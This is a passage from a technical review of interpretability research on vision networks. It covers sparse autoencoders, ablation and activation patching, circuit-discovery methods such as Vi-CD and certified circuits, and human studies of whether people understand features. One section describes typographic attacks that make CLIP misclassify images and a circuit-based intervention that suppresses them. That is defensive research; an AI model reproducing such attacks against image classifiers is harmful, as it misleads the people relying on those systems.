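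These circuits contain less information than the 2020 circuits in one respect. A weight in the curve circuit is the same for every image and shows where in the window a short arc must lie. A link in the replacement model is an estimate for one image, and it skips the attention heads and small networks that do the computing. The team acknowledges that their model doesn't explain what those parts do. Each layer also has an extra node for whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. One of these error nodes appears in the circuit for a feature that detects the left side of an object, so part of that explanation has no interpretation.

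*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) objects that links found on particular inputs may not reflect what the network does on all inputs. It instead uses a transcoder, which takes the input of a layer's small network and predicts the output as a sum of learned directions. A transcoder can replace the computation, whereas an autoencoder only describes the activations at one point. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) extends the idea by predicting each output from the learned features of all layers up to and including that one. But a transcoder is also only an approximation, and those in *Metonymic Circuits* keep 1,024 directions active at a time, compared with eight in the DINOv2 dictionary, so their descriptions are much longer.

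### Whether another training run gives the same features

An autoencoder begins training with random weights. If its features belong to the vision network, training it again from different random weights should produce the same features.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries from four runs on the same data. They paired the directions in one dictionary with those in another so that the pairs matched as closely as possible, then averaged the cosines of the angles between paired directions. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For TopK autoencoders on DINOv2, the average was 0.54, which they interpret, as a first approximation, as half the features surviving and half being new. But the average would also be 0.54 if every pair were about 57 degrees apart, and then no feature would have survived intact.

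Their solution is to require every direction to be close to a weighted average of real activations, which they summarise as 32,000 cluster centres. This raised the average cosine to 0.93, while the autoencoder still reproduced 89% of the variation. However, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) cites work by Brzozowski and Chung that traces this stability to how the directions are initialised and to the measure itself. The code outline in *Archetypal SAE* starts each direction at one of the cluster centres, so two runs that share the same centres in the same order would begin with the same dictionary and could agree for that reason alone.

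Agreement between runs also doesn't make features correct, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary list would agree perfectly. Fel, Lubana and colleagues therefore compared the learned directions with the weights that the network's last layer assigns to each class, which the network is known to use. In a ResNet, the average cosine between a class's weights and the closest learned direction rose from 0.31 to 0.62 with the largest dictionaries. They also made collages of four objects and tested whether each kind of object had its own feature. Accuracy on DINOv2 rose from 81% to 94%. The 81% is less impressive than it seems, because in a set with 20 kinds of object, a feature that never activated would be right for the 80% of collages that don't contain its object.

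Two features can also point the same way and still be active in different places. Li tested whether matched features have similar effects by removing a feature from a vision transformer, separately removing the closest match found by a second autoencoder, and comparing the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the original change. Li used DINOv2 and SigLIP, which matches images with text, in three settings with five ordinary autoencoders each. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions, so the matches were better than chance.

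Li also gives a formula for how much the two features differ in what they add to the layer:

difference = 1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*

where *c* is the cosine between their directions, *ρ* is the agreement between their activations across patches, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two equally strong features with nearly identical directions (*c* = 0.98) but imperfectly matched activations (*ρ* = 0.8) differ by 2 − 1.57 = 0.43, well above the limit of 0.25. Applying that limit to the formula predicted the outcome of the full test wrongly for at most 1.3% of pairs. Comparing directions alone can therefore make features look more reproducible than they are. Li's autoencoders learned from only 4,000 images, however, and the shares might be higher with more data.

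A feature that fails to reappear in another training run may still reflect something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close counterpart in about 75% of the other runs, and most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many. But the unstable features from different runs occupied largely the same part of activation space, which each run seemed to divide along different directions.

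Nobody has shown that this explanation holds for vision, but it could plausibly apply to curve detectors. If the network represents orientation as a continuous quantity, as *Structuring Sparsity* proposes, one autoencoder run could learn detectors at 0, 36 and 72 degrees and another at 18, 54 and 90, and both could reconstruct the activations well. The autoencoder would then determine which orientations in the network's continuous range get detectors. Gorton's additional curve detectors may be extra samples from that range, in which case it makes little sense to ask exactly how many curve detectors InceptionV1 has.

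### What a list of directions can miss

The autoencoders for DINOv2 leave roughly a tenth of the variation in the activations unexplained. That remainder could matter more than its size suggests, because training selects features by how much they add to the activations, regardless of their effect on the network's output. A direction that contributes 10 at one patch in a thousand adds only 0.1 to the average squared size of the activations, while one that contributes 1 at every patch adds 1. With limited room in the dictionary, training would keep the common direction, even if recognising a traffic light depended on the rare one.

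A more basic problem is that an autoencoder returns a list of directions whether or not the network stores its features as directions. Fel, Wang and colleagues found several signs that DINOv2 doesn't quite store them that way. Three of the directions they found were active throughout the dataset and encoded whether a patch lay on the left, on the right or at the bottom, whereas the method assumes that features are rarely active. Some directions formed opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts, which are better understood as two ends of one scale. The dictionary also contained more clusters of similar directions than at the start of training, although the theory behind superposition predicts that features stay as close to perpendicular as possible.

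They propose instead that each patch's list of numbers is a sum of several weighted averages. One might place the patch near "rabbit" among a few typical animals, another near "brown" among a few typical colours. This is still a hypothesis, but it is plausible because attention heads produce weighted averages of this kind and add them together. If it is right, a feature is a bounded region around a typical example. Activation maximisation along a learned direction would then overshoot the typical rabbit and reach activations that no real rabbit produces.

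## Removing and patching parts of the network

An optimised image shows that a pattern can excite a unit, and a Network Dissection score shows that the unit's activity overlaps with a labelled concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that neither result shows whether the network would behave differently without the unit. To find out, researchers have to change the network while it runs and measure the effect on its output.

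### Removing one unit

The simplest intervention is ablation, which usually means fixing a unit's activation at zero for every image. If accuracy then falls, the network was using the unit.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

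(*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *n*)

where *m* is the unit's average activation on its preferred class and *n* is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on zebras and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1. The team removed units one at a time from three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for CIFAR-10 (a set of tiny photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet.

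Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, although early layers accounted for nearly all of this effect. In the ResNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or searching for the input that most activates a single unit, as activation maximisation does, "may be misleading".

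This warning goes further than the experiment supports. A curve detector responds to clocks, wheels and cups, so it has low class selectivity even though it detects one clear feature. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features. They also measured damage over all classes together, which can hide a large effect on a few classes.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a unit affected each class separately. One unit in their AlexNet, which sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points for bedrooms and 23 for youth hostels. Every class had the same number of test images, so a loss of 38 points across two of the 365 classes lowers overall accuracy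 by only about 0.1 points. Small gains elsewhere can also offset losses, as *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) notes.

Many units resembled the bed unit. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, and removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units does less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it does more damage to the worst-affected class. In the examples they inspected, the damaged classes matched what the unit's top images showed. This supports the older programme's labels, since someone who had seen only the pictures of beds could have predicted which classes would lose accuracy.

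Removing several units at once does more damage than removing one. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most to a class's accuracy, that accuracy fell by about 28 points on average. Removing ten lowered it by more than 40 points. Removing random units had a negligible effect.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau and colleagues found that the four units whose removal most harmed a network's recognition of ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. They also tried the reverse, keeping only the 20 most important of the layer's 512 units, and accuracy on ski resorts fell by 3.7%, to 77.7%. They had ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on separate ones, so the result doesn't come from choosing units that happened to suit the test images.

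Removing a unit tests whether it is necessary, while keeping only a few units tests whether those few are enough. The results can differ because networks contain redundant units. Suppose two units both output 1 for a dog, and a later layer outputs "dog" whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. Either unit is enough, so removing just one doesn't change the output. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that such redundancy can make single-unit ablation misleading.

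Ablating a trained network also can't show whether it needed to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks did not need to learn it, and learning it sometimes made them worse. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* found that selectivity matters early in training. These results don't change the finding that the network Zhou and colleagues studied relied on its bed unit, though a different network might recognise bedrooms without one.

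### Replacing activations with those from another image

The effect of an ablation depends partly on what replaces the missing activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. Activation patching takes the replacement from a real run. A researcher runs the network on a clean image that contains the object of interest and on a corrupted image, which is similar but lacks the object. The researcher then repeats one run with some activations copied from the other.

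Patching finds the parts of a network that carry the difference between two particular images, as the toy corner detector, max(0, V + H − 4), shows. Let the clean image be the corner of a white square, with V = 3, H = 3 and an output of 2. Let the corrupted image be a plain horizontal edge, with V = 0, H = 3 and an output of 0. Copying V from the corrupted run into the clean one lowers the output to 0. Copying H changes nothing because H is 3 in both runs, even though the detector would output 0 if H were 0. If the corrupted image had been a plain vertical edge, the same test would have identified H instead of V.

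### How Vi-CD finds a circuit

Automated methods are meant to replace the months of reading that the curve circuit required. In 2022 Hamblin and colleagues pruned convolutional networks to the parts that preserve a chosen feature, and in 2023 Rajaram and colleagues extracted circuits for particular concepts from the functional connections between layers. Both methods select units or features. Conmy and colleagues had meanwhile automated a search over the connections in language models, removing them one at a time and using activation patching to see which mattered.

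*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, April 2026) extended this approach to vision transformers with a method called Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD). To find the circuit for zebras, Vi-CD starts with 128 photographs of zebras that the model classifies correctly. Each photograph has a corrupted version, in which a program has cut out the zebra and an image generator has filled the hole with plausible background. The model processes both versions, and Vi-CD records what each part of the model contributes.

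Vi-CD treats the model as a graph. The nodes are the model's input and output, the attention heads, and the small networks that follow them. A node receives the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, because each adds its output to the residual stream. An edge is one node's contribution to a later node's input. To save time, Vi-CD treats all the attention heads in a layer as a single receiver, though each still sends its output separately. For a model with twelve layers of twelve heads, this gives about 2,000 edges.

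Edges in the circuit carry their values from the clean image, and all other edges carry theirs from the corrupted image. Suppose a part receives 4, 1 and 2 from three earlier parts on the clean image, and 0, 1 and 1 on the corrupted image. In the full model, it receives a total of 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. If the circuit contains only the first edge, it receives 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

Vi-CD starts with every edge in the circuit and tests them one at a time. It switches an edge to its corrupted value and measures how much the model's score for "zebra" changes, which Żukowska and colleagues call the target logit difference. If the change is below a threshold, Vi-CD permanently removes the edge before testing the next one. The researchers chose a threshold for each class that kept more than 80% of the model's performance.

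In the example, the middle edge can be removed without changing the output because it carries 1 in both runs. The savannah is deliberately kept in both versions of the photograph, so connections that carry only background tend to drop out of the circuit. The model may still be using them, since they continue to supply the same information during the test, as H does in the toy detector. The circuit is better described as the route by which the zebra affects the answer, given what the model already gets from the background.

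### Results on ViT-B and OpenCLIP

A circuit is faithful if restricting the model's computation to it preserves performance on the task. Żukowska and colleagues measure faithfulness by accuracy, the share of photographs from the class that the restricted model still classifies correctly. They prune by the change in score instead, because they recommend using different measures for pruning and testing.

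They tested two transformers, an ordinary ImageNet classifier called ViT-B and an open version of CLIP called OpenCLIP. They compared Vi-CD with random pruning and with two faster methods from language-model research. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the gradient to estimate every edge's effect without patching each one. EAP-IG improves the estimate by calculating gradients at several steps between the corrupted and the clean input.

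On ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits kept nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges, or under about 200. EAP-IG, the best of the alternatives, needed roughly ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy, and EAP did little better than random pruning. On OpenCLIP, Vi-CD also reached high accuracy with very few edges, while the other methods' accuracy stayed low until they kept far more. A drawback of Vi-CD is that it has to patch every edge at least once. It's also unclear how many classes the comparison covers. The main text mentions every ImageNet class, but the appendix describes circuits for the ten classes in the smaller Imagenette set and lists thresholds for 20 classes.

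Accuracy on a single class is a weak test by itself, because a circuit that labelled every picture "zebra" would get all the zebras right. Żukowska and colleagues also merged the circuits for two classes and tested the result on images of both. They report that the merged circuits could tell the classes apart without further training, which a circuit that always gives the same label could not do.

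The circuits also overlap more when the classes are similar. The circuits for two breeds of corgi share many more edges with each other than with the circuit for a revolver, which is closest to the circuits for rifles.

A further experiment used circuits to change the model's behaviour. Writing "orange" across a photograph of something else can make CLIP classify the picture as an orange. For 13 words that worked well as attacks, Żukowska and colleagues found the circuit that carries the effect of the text. They averaged the difference between activations with and without the text to get a direction for each part of the circuit. Then they subtracted the component in that direction from the activations for new images.

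With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. With text around the border, success fell from 39.5% to 3.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 57.1% to 49.9%. The team chose to report each result at the intervention strength that reduced the attack's success by 90%, so the small loss of accuracy is more informative than the size of that reduction, which follows from that choice. Intervening on random edges suppressed the attack much less consistently.

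The difference from random edges was smaller in a test where the model had to match photographs with captions, some of which had dangerous words added. The measure of how often the model chose these altered captions fell from 11.7% without intervention to 5.2% when targeting the assault-rifle circuit and 9.1% when targeting random edges. Around 40% of the improvement therefore didn't depend on finding the right edges.

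### Two kinds of circuit

The meaning of "circuit" has changed since *Zoom In*. The curve circuit is a feature circuit, in which the units have labels and a reader can predict from the weights what will excite or inhibit a detector.

A faithful circuit from Vi-CD might include an edge from the third attention head in layer 4 to the small network in layer 7. The experiment shows that the edge helps carry the zebra's influence to the answer, but not whether it carries stripes, legs or the outline of a horse. Whole heads and blocks are also large, and the small network in one layer of ViT-B contains thousands of units. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that future work identify which neurons within an edge carry interpretable information. Researchers also disagree about whether an unlabelled circuit already counts as an explanation.

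Unlike *Zoom In*, Vi-CD has an explicit rule for leaving a connection out of its faithful circuit, and it measures how much is lost by doing so. Putting the handwritten curve detectors into InceptionV1 would provide the same kind of evidence for a feature circuit.

The two kinds can be combined. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* traces how CLIP and DINO recognise abstract ideas in icons, such as anger in a picture of a red face and flames. The nodes in its circuits are learned features, and the links are estimates for one image, as in the replacement model. A program starts from the score for "angry" and follows the positive links back through the model. Features for colours and simple shapes dominate the early layers, followed by features for objects such as fire, and then the abstract idea. The paper reports that interventions confirmed the role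 of these intermediate features.

The labels in these circuits come from correlations. A language model lists the concrete things visible in each icon, and the program finds the words whose presence best matches a feature's activation over many icons. It then discards any word that doesn't apply to the current icon, so a feature that responds to both red and circles gets the label "red" on a red icon with no circle. This makes a diagram easier to read but can hide that a feature is polysemantic.

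### Circuits that change with the images

Repeating the search with other photographs of the same class gives a somewhat different circuit. Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 images. They compared the circuits by intersection over union, the measure that Network Dissection uses for pixels, and the scores were between 0.6 and 0.8. For example, two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 edges would score 80 / 120 = 0.67. Agreement improved steadily as the number of images rose from 8 to 128, and edges from attention heads were the least stable.

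One cause of variation between samples is redundancy. If two edges carry the same information, removing the first one tested has little effect, but the other then becomes essential and stays. A slight change in the images can reverse which edge is removed, and this affects every later test. Żukowska and colleagues therefore think it may be better to speak of a range of plausible circuits than of a single true one. Other researchers have proved that several circuits can fit the same behaviour. A more worrying possible cause of the variation is that the search has picked up accidental properties of the photographs.

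In *Certified Circuits* (ICML 2026), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues try to remove this variation. They start with a set of images of one class and any existing method of finding circuits. In each of 1,000 runs, they delete each image from the set with probability *p* and apply the method to the rest. They then count how often each part of the network appeared in the circuit. A part enters the certified circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, with an allowance for chance. If it is absent from more than a share τ, it is certified as outside the circuit. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the part out.

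Suppose τ is 0.95, a unit for watch dials appears in 990 of the 1,000 circuits, and a unit for wrists appears in 700. A majority vote would include both units, but the certified circuit includes only the dial unit.

This procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee. An edit adds, removes or replaces one image. The number of edits that the guarantee covers is

*r* = floor( log(1.5 − τ) / log *p* )

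where "floor" means rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.9, the formula gives log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so *r* is 5.

The formula follows from the random deletions. If someone replaces five images, the chance that a random subset contains none of them is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Such a subset is the same whether it came from the original set or the edited one, so the edits can change the result in at most 41% of runs. A part that had at least 95% of the votes therefore keeps at least 54%, which is still a majority. With six edits, that minimum falls to 48%, and the guarantee fails.

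Anani and colleagues say that the certified circuit stays unchanged, but their proof only shows that the majority stays on the same side. A part whose share falls from 95% to 54% would no longer pass the 95% threshold. If someone repeated the whole procedure on the edited images, the method could abstain on that part, and the circuit would be different.

For the main results on vision, Anani and colleagues used *p* = 0.6, which gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17 and so covers a single edit. They had 50 images per class, so a higher *p* would have left too few. Deleting 90% of them, for example, would leave about five for each run. With 1,000 images per class, they covered 59 edits and still beat the ordinary method.

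### Accuracy and size of certified circuits

Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, made up of units at the end of each of the network's four main stages. The ordinary method scored each unit by its estimated relevance to the class and kept the highest-scoring share in each stage. To test a circuit, the team set all other units in those stages to zero and measured accuracy on images of the class. They also used four harder image sets: ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers), OOD-CV (objects in unusual poses and surroundings), ImageNet-C (here, blurred images) and ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes). The table gives each method's best accuracy and, in brackets, the share of units in the circuit that achieved it.

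| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate in every row. They also beat circuits chosen by a simple majority of the same 1,000 runs, so the strict threshold improves on averaging alone. The paper's headline figure of up to 80% fewer components comes from a language model. The largest reduction on images was 52%, for ordinary ImageNet photographs.

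Strangely, however, a third of a network recognises 94% of the photographs in ImageNet-A, while the whole network recognises 7%. Anani and colleagues attribute this to the unstable units, which they say respond to misleading details and reduce accuracy. In their example of a digital watch, the certified units respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the units on which the method abstained respond to hands and wrists.

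Another possible explanation is that removing the units that support other classes leaves the network with few other classes to output. The team tested each circuit only on images assigned to its own class, so a circuit that always output that class would score 100%. The ImageNet-O result supports this explanation, because if the objects really lie outside the 1,000 classes, none of ImageNet's labels is right for them, and a score of 98% can't mean that the circuits recognised them. Running the crocodile circuit on pictures of watches and counting how often it outputs "crocodile" would help to decide between the two explanations.

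The accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs is also weak evidence because the team tested the circuits on the same 50 images per class that they had used to find them. The gain also depends on how the team scored units. When they ranked units by average activation instead of relevance, certification raised accuracy on these photographs only from 80% to 82%. On a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points on any of the five sets. Anani and colleagues did not apply certification to Vi-CD.

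The evidence for stability is stronger than the evidence for accuracy. When the team repeated the certification 40 times with different random deletions, the resulting circuits had an average intersection over union of 0.97. When the team searched again with images from the harder sets, certified circuits also changed less than ordinary ones on most of those sets.

A circuit, like a learned dictionary, can be stable but wrong. The images may share a bias that small changes to the set don't remove. If all 50 photographs of crocodiles showed a riverbank, units for muddy water could appear in nearly every run, and replacing one photograph would still leave them in a majority of runs.

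## Experiments on whether people understand the features

Removing a unit can show that a network relies on it, but not that someone who has looked at the unit's pictures knows what it responds to. A person who understands a unit should be able to predict how it will respond to an image they haven't seen. Several teams have tested this with methods from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures people's responses to controlled stimuli.

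### Choosing the photograph that excites a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested optimised images made for InceptionV1 with the 2017 recipe. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. Between the two groups were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant picked the one they thought would strongly activate the unit, then learned whether they were right. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

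Ten people took part in the main experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images as references and 92% of the time with ImageNet photographs, which the team had included as a simple baseline. They were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. With no references, they did little better than guessing.

Another experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between participants who knew about convolutional networks and those who didn't. It also varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 65% for optimised images and 73% for photographs. The single-image result matters because publications often show only one optimised image per unit. Units that looked especially easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant.

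Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could, to measure the most that the images could help. The task also favours photographs, since the new images are photographs from the same dataset. If a unit's strongest images all show dogs on grass, a participant can match grass with grass and be right without knowing whether the unit responds to the dog. The experiment doesn't test the main argument for optimised images, which is that they avoid this confusion.

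### Predicting what happens when part of an image is hidden

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test whether optimised images help people understand what causes a unit to activate. They reasoned that anyone who knows the cause can predict the effect of changing it. For example, a unit might respond to dogs' eyes. The photographs that excite it also show snouts and ears, while a good optimised image shows mainly eyes. Participants could then be shown two copies of a new photograph of a dog, one with the eyes covered and one with an ear covered. Someone who knows that the unit responds to eyes will predict a higher activation for the copy with the covered ear, but someone who has seen only photographs of dogs' faces can't be sure. If optimised images provide causal information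 that photographs lack, people who see optimised images should predict more accurately than people who see only photographs.

For each trial, the team took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made copies with a plain square, 90 pixels wide, covering each possible location. They kept the copies with the highest and lowest remaining activation and asked participants which of the two would activate the unit more. The participants were crowd workers in five groups of 50. One group saw optimised images as references, one saw photographs, one saw a mixture, and one saw photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The last group saw no references.

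The group with optimised images was right 67% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 68%). The groups with other references scored between 66% and 67%, and the group without references scored 60%. The optimised images helped, but no more than photographs did, and they removed less than a fifth of the errors that people made without references. Two of the researchers took the same test and also did about equally well with every kind of reference.

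People could score above 50% without references because they can guess that hiding the main object matters more than hiding a patch of sky. The square covers about a sixth of a 224-by-224-pixel image, so it often hides several features at once. This makes the test less sensitive to fine distinctions, such as the difference between an eye and the face around it.

The result is still strong evidence against the claim that these pictures give people a better causal understanding than photographs. It doesn't contradict the simpler claim that the pattern in an optimised image excites the unit, because people may fail to recognise that pattern in a photograph or not know which part of the picture matters.

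Fel and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2023 on pictures from MACO, their method for making optimised images look more natural. In a pilot with 42 people, even participants who saw no pictures were right 83% of the time, because the less harmful square often fell on the background. For the main experiment, they moved that square to another object or to a different part of the same object.

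They then analysed the answers of 174 people, each of whom completed 57 trials on class scores from VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Pictures made with the 2017 recipe were not significantly better than no pictures. MACO's pictures multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with no pictures. For another group, the team added a mask that faded out the parts of each MACO picture that mattered least during optimisation, and these pictures roughly doubled the odds compared with no pictures. The two MACO groups did not differ significantly. If people were right 60% of the time without pictures, their accuracy would rise to 79% with MACO's unmasked pictures and 75% with the masked ones. The vision transformer was the hardest network to interpret.

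This is good evidence that MACO improves on the older method for class scores, but the experiment had no group that saw photographs, so it can't show whether MACO's pictures are better than dataset examples. The task is also easy for class scores, because a participant who recognises a crocodile in the picture only needs to choose the copy in which more of the crocodile is visible. An inner unit, by contrast, may respond to something that has no name. The team also excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance. Such scores usually mean that someone misread the question, but people misled by the pictures would also score below chance.

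### Nine networks of different sizes

Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because they have more units and less need to store several features in each. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the forced-choice task of 2020. They compared nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images collected online. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, of which 76,000 responses passed the team's quality checks.

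With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets gave better results. ConvNeXt and a vision transformer did worse than InceptionV1, the oldest network in the comparison. Photographs were again more helpful than optimised images for all seven convolutional networks. This was true even of a network trained to resist adversarial examples, whose optimised images were much more helpful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. The team tested the two vision transformers only with photographs, because no generally accepted way to make optimised images for them existed.

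The 80% score depends on using the most extreme photographs as the new images. The team repeated the experiment on two networks with photographs from the 99th percentile, which still activated the unit more strongly than 99% of images. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and nearly to chance when they were optimised images. Units that were easy to interpret in the original task were not always easy to interpret in the new one.

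A unit might respond to one thing at its maximum and something else at lower activations, which would make the harder task unfair. The team found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of extreme values. They concluded that the two sets of photographs probably reflect the same behaviour. This doesn't follow, because activations with different causes can still form a smooth distribution. In unit 379, for example, the share of true curves changed gradually with the strength of activation. The harder task is still fair in one sense, because someone who knew what the unit does at all levels of activation would pass it. The low scores show that people who see only the strongest examples don't learn this.

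### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing all roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, according to the 2023 study. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel therefore automated the task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). Their program measures how similar each new photograph looks to the references, and a simple classifier uses these similarities to choose between the two new photographs. A unit counts as more interpretable the more often the classifier chooses correctly.

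The program's scores correlate well with those from people. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* also reports a new experiment with human participants to validate the program's predictions. The automatic scores suggest that most networks have many interpretable units, and that networks differ mainly in how many very uninterpretable ones they have. A related proposal, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), also uses a simulated version of the forced-choice task in place of human judgements.

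However, automatic measures don't always agree with people. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared the two on methods that explain a network's decisions, and found that the automatic measures did not reflect what people found useful. The 2024 program agrees with people better because the team designed it to imitate a particular human task. But if people can do well on that task without understanding the unit, the program probably can too.

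### Right answers without understanding

A participant can often choose correctly by ruling out the wrong answer. Suppose the images that activate a unit least all show monkeys, and one of the two new photographs shows a monkey. The participant can then pick the other photograph without knowing what the unit detects. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, identified this problem and tried to remove it by choosing weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, so that participants had to look for something more specific than the kind of object. They reported that this only partly worked.

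In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later measured how much the shortcut contributes. They repeated the original task on two networks from the nine-model study, but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images reveal almost nothing about the unit, so people who relied on them should have scored at chance, 50%. Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 participants), both significantly above chance.

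The nine-model study reported scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines from these scores, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for ViT-B/32 and so reverses the ranking. But the difference nearly disappears when each gain is measured as a share of the possible gain, which was only 40 points for ResNet-50 and about 46 for ViT-B/32. By that measure, both networks score about 58%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the original ranking was unreliable than that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret.

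Participants can get part of the way to an accuracy of 80% by elimination, so the earlier scores may overstate how well they understood the units. This is less of a problem in one respect for the 2020 comparison between photographs and optimised images, because the same ten people judged units from the same network with both kinds of reference. However, the weakly activating references were photographs in one condition and synthetic images in the other. A participant can probably rule out a monkey more easily after seeing photographs of monkeys than after seeing synthetic images, so some of the ten-point advantage of photographs may come from easier elimination.

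### Single units compared with learned directions

The 2024 experiments by Colin and colleagues mainly tested whether people understand learned directions better than single units. The team took 80 units from ResNet50 and 80 from VGG16. For each unit, they collected the 300 photographs that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to look for ten directions in the unit's layer that together reproduced the activations on those photographs. Like a sparse autoencoder, this method rewrites activations as sums of directions, but it allows no negative numbers. For each unit, they then tested the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs.

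Of the 481 people who took part, 392 passed the quality checks. Each saw either units or directions and completed 40 trials of the forced-choice task with photographs as references.

| Experiment | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People understood directions better than units in all three experiments, and the advantage on ResNet50 grew when the team matched the categories. People also understood directions from deeper layers better than those from early layers, while units showed no significant trend. Directions influenced the networks' answers at least as much as the units they replaced, so the team had not gained clarity by choosing unimportant directions.

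The comparison between networks also depended on whether people were tested on single units or directions. People did about equally well on single units from ResNet50 and VGG16, but significantly better on ResNet50's directions than on VGG16's. ResNet50's directions are spread over more units, as we would expect if it stores more features in superposition. If so, a test of single units would underestimate how much of ResNet50 people can understand.

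The advantage probably comes partly from how the team selected directions. If a unit responds to cats and cars, the method may find one direction for each and keep the more common one. People will find that direction clearer than the unit, but the test leaves out the unit's response to the other category. A complete comparison would include all the directions needed to account for the unit. The team recommends testing directions learned from a whole layer. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* comes closer to this on AlexNet. It reports that principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, explain the network more completely and more clearly than single units.

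### Where a feature is active and what it represents

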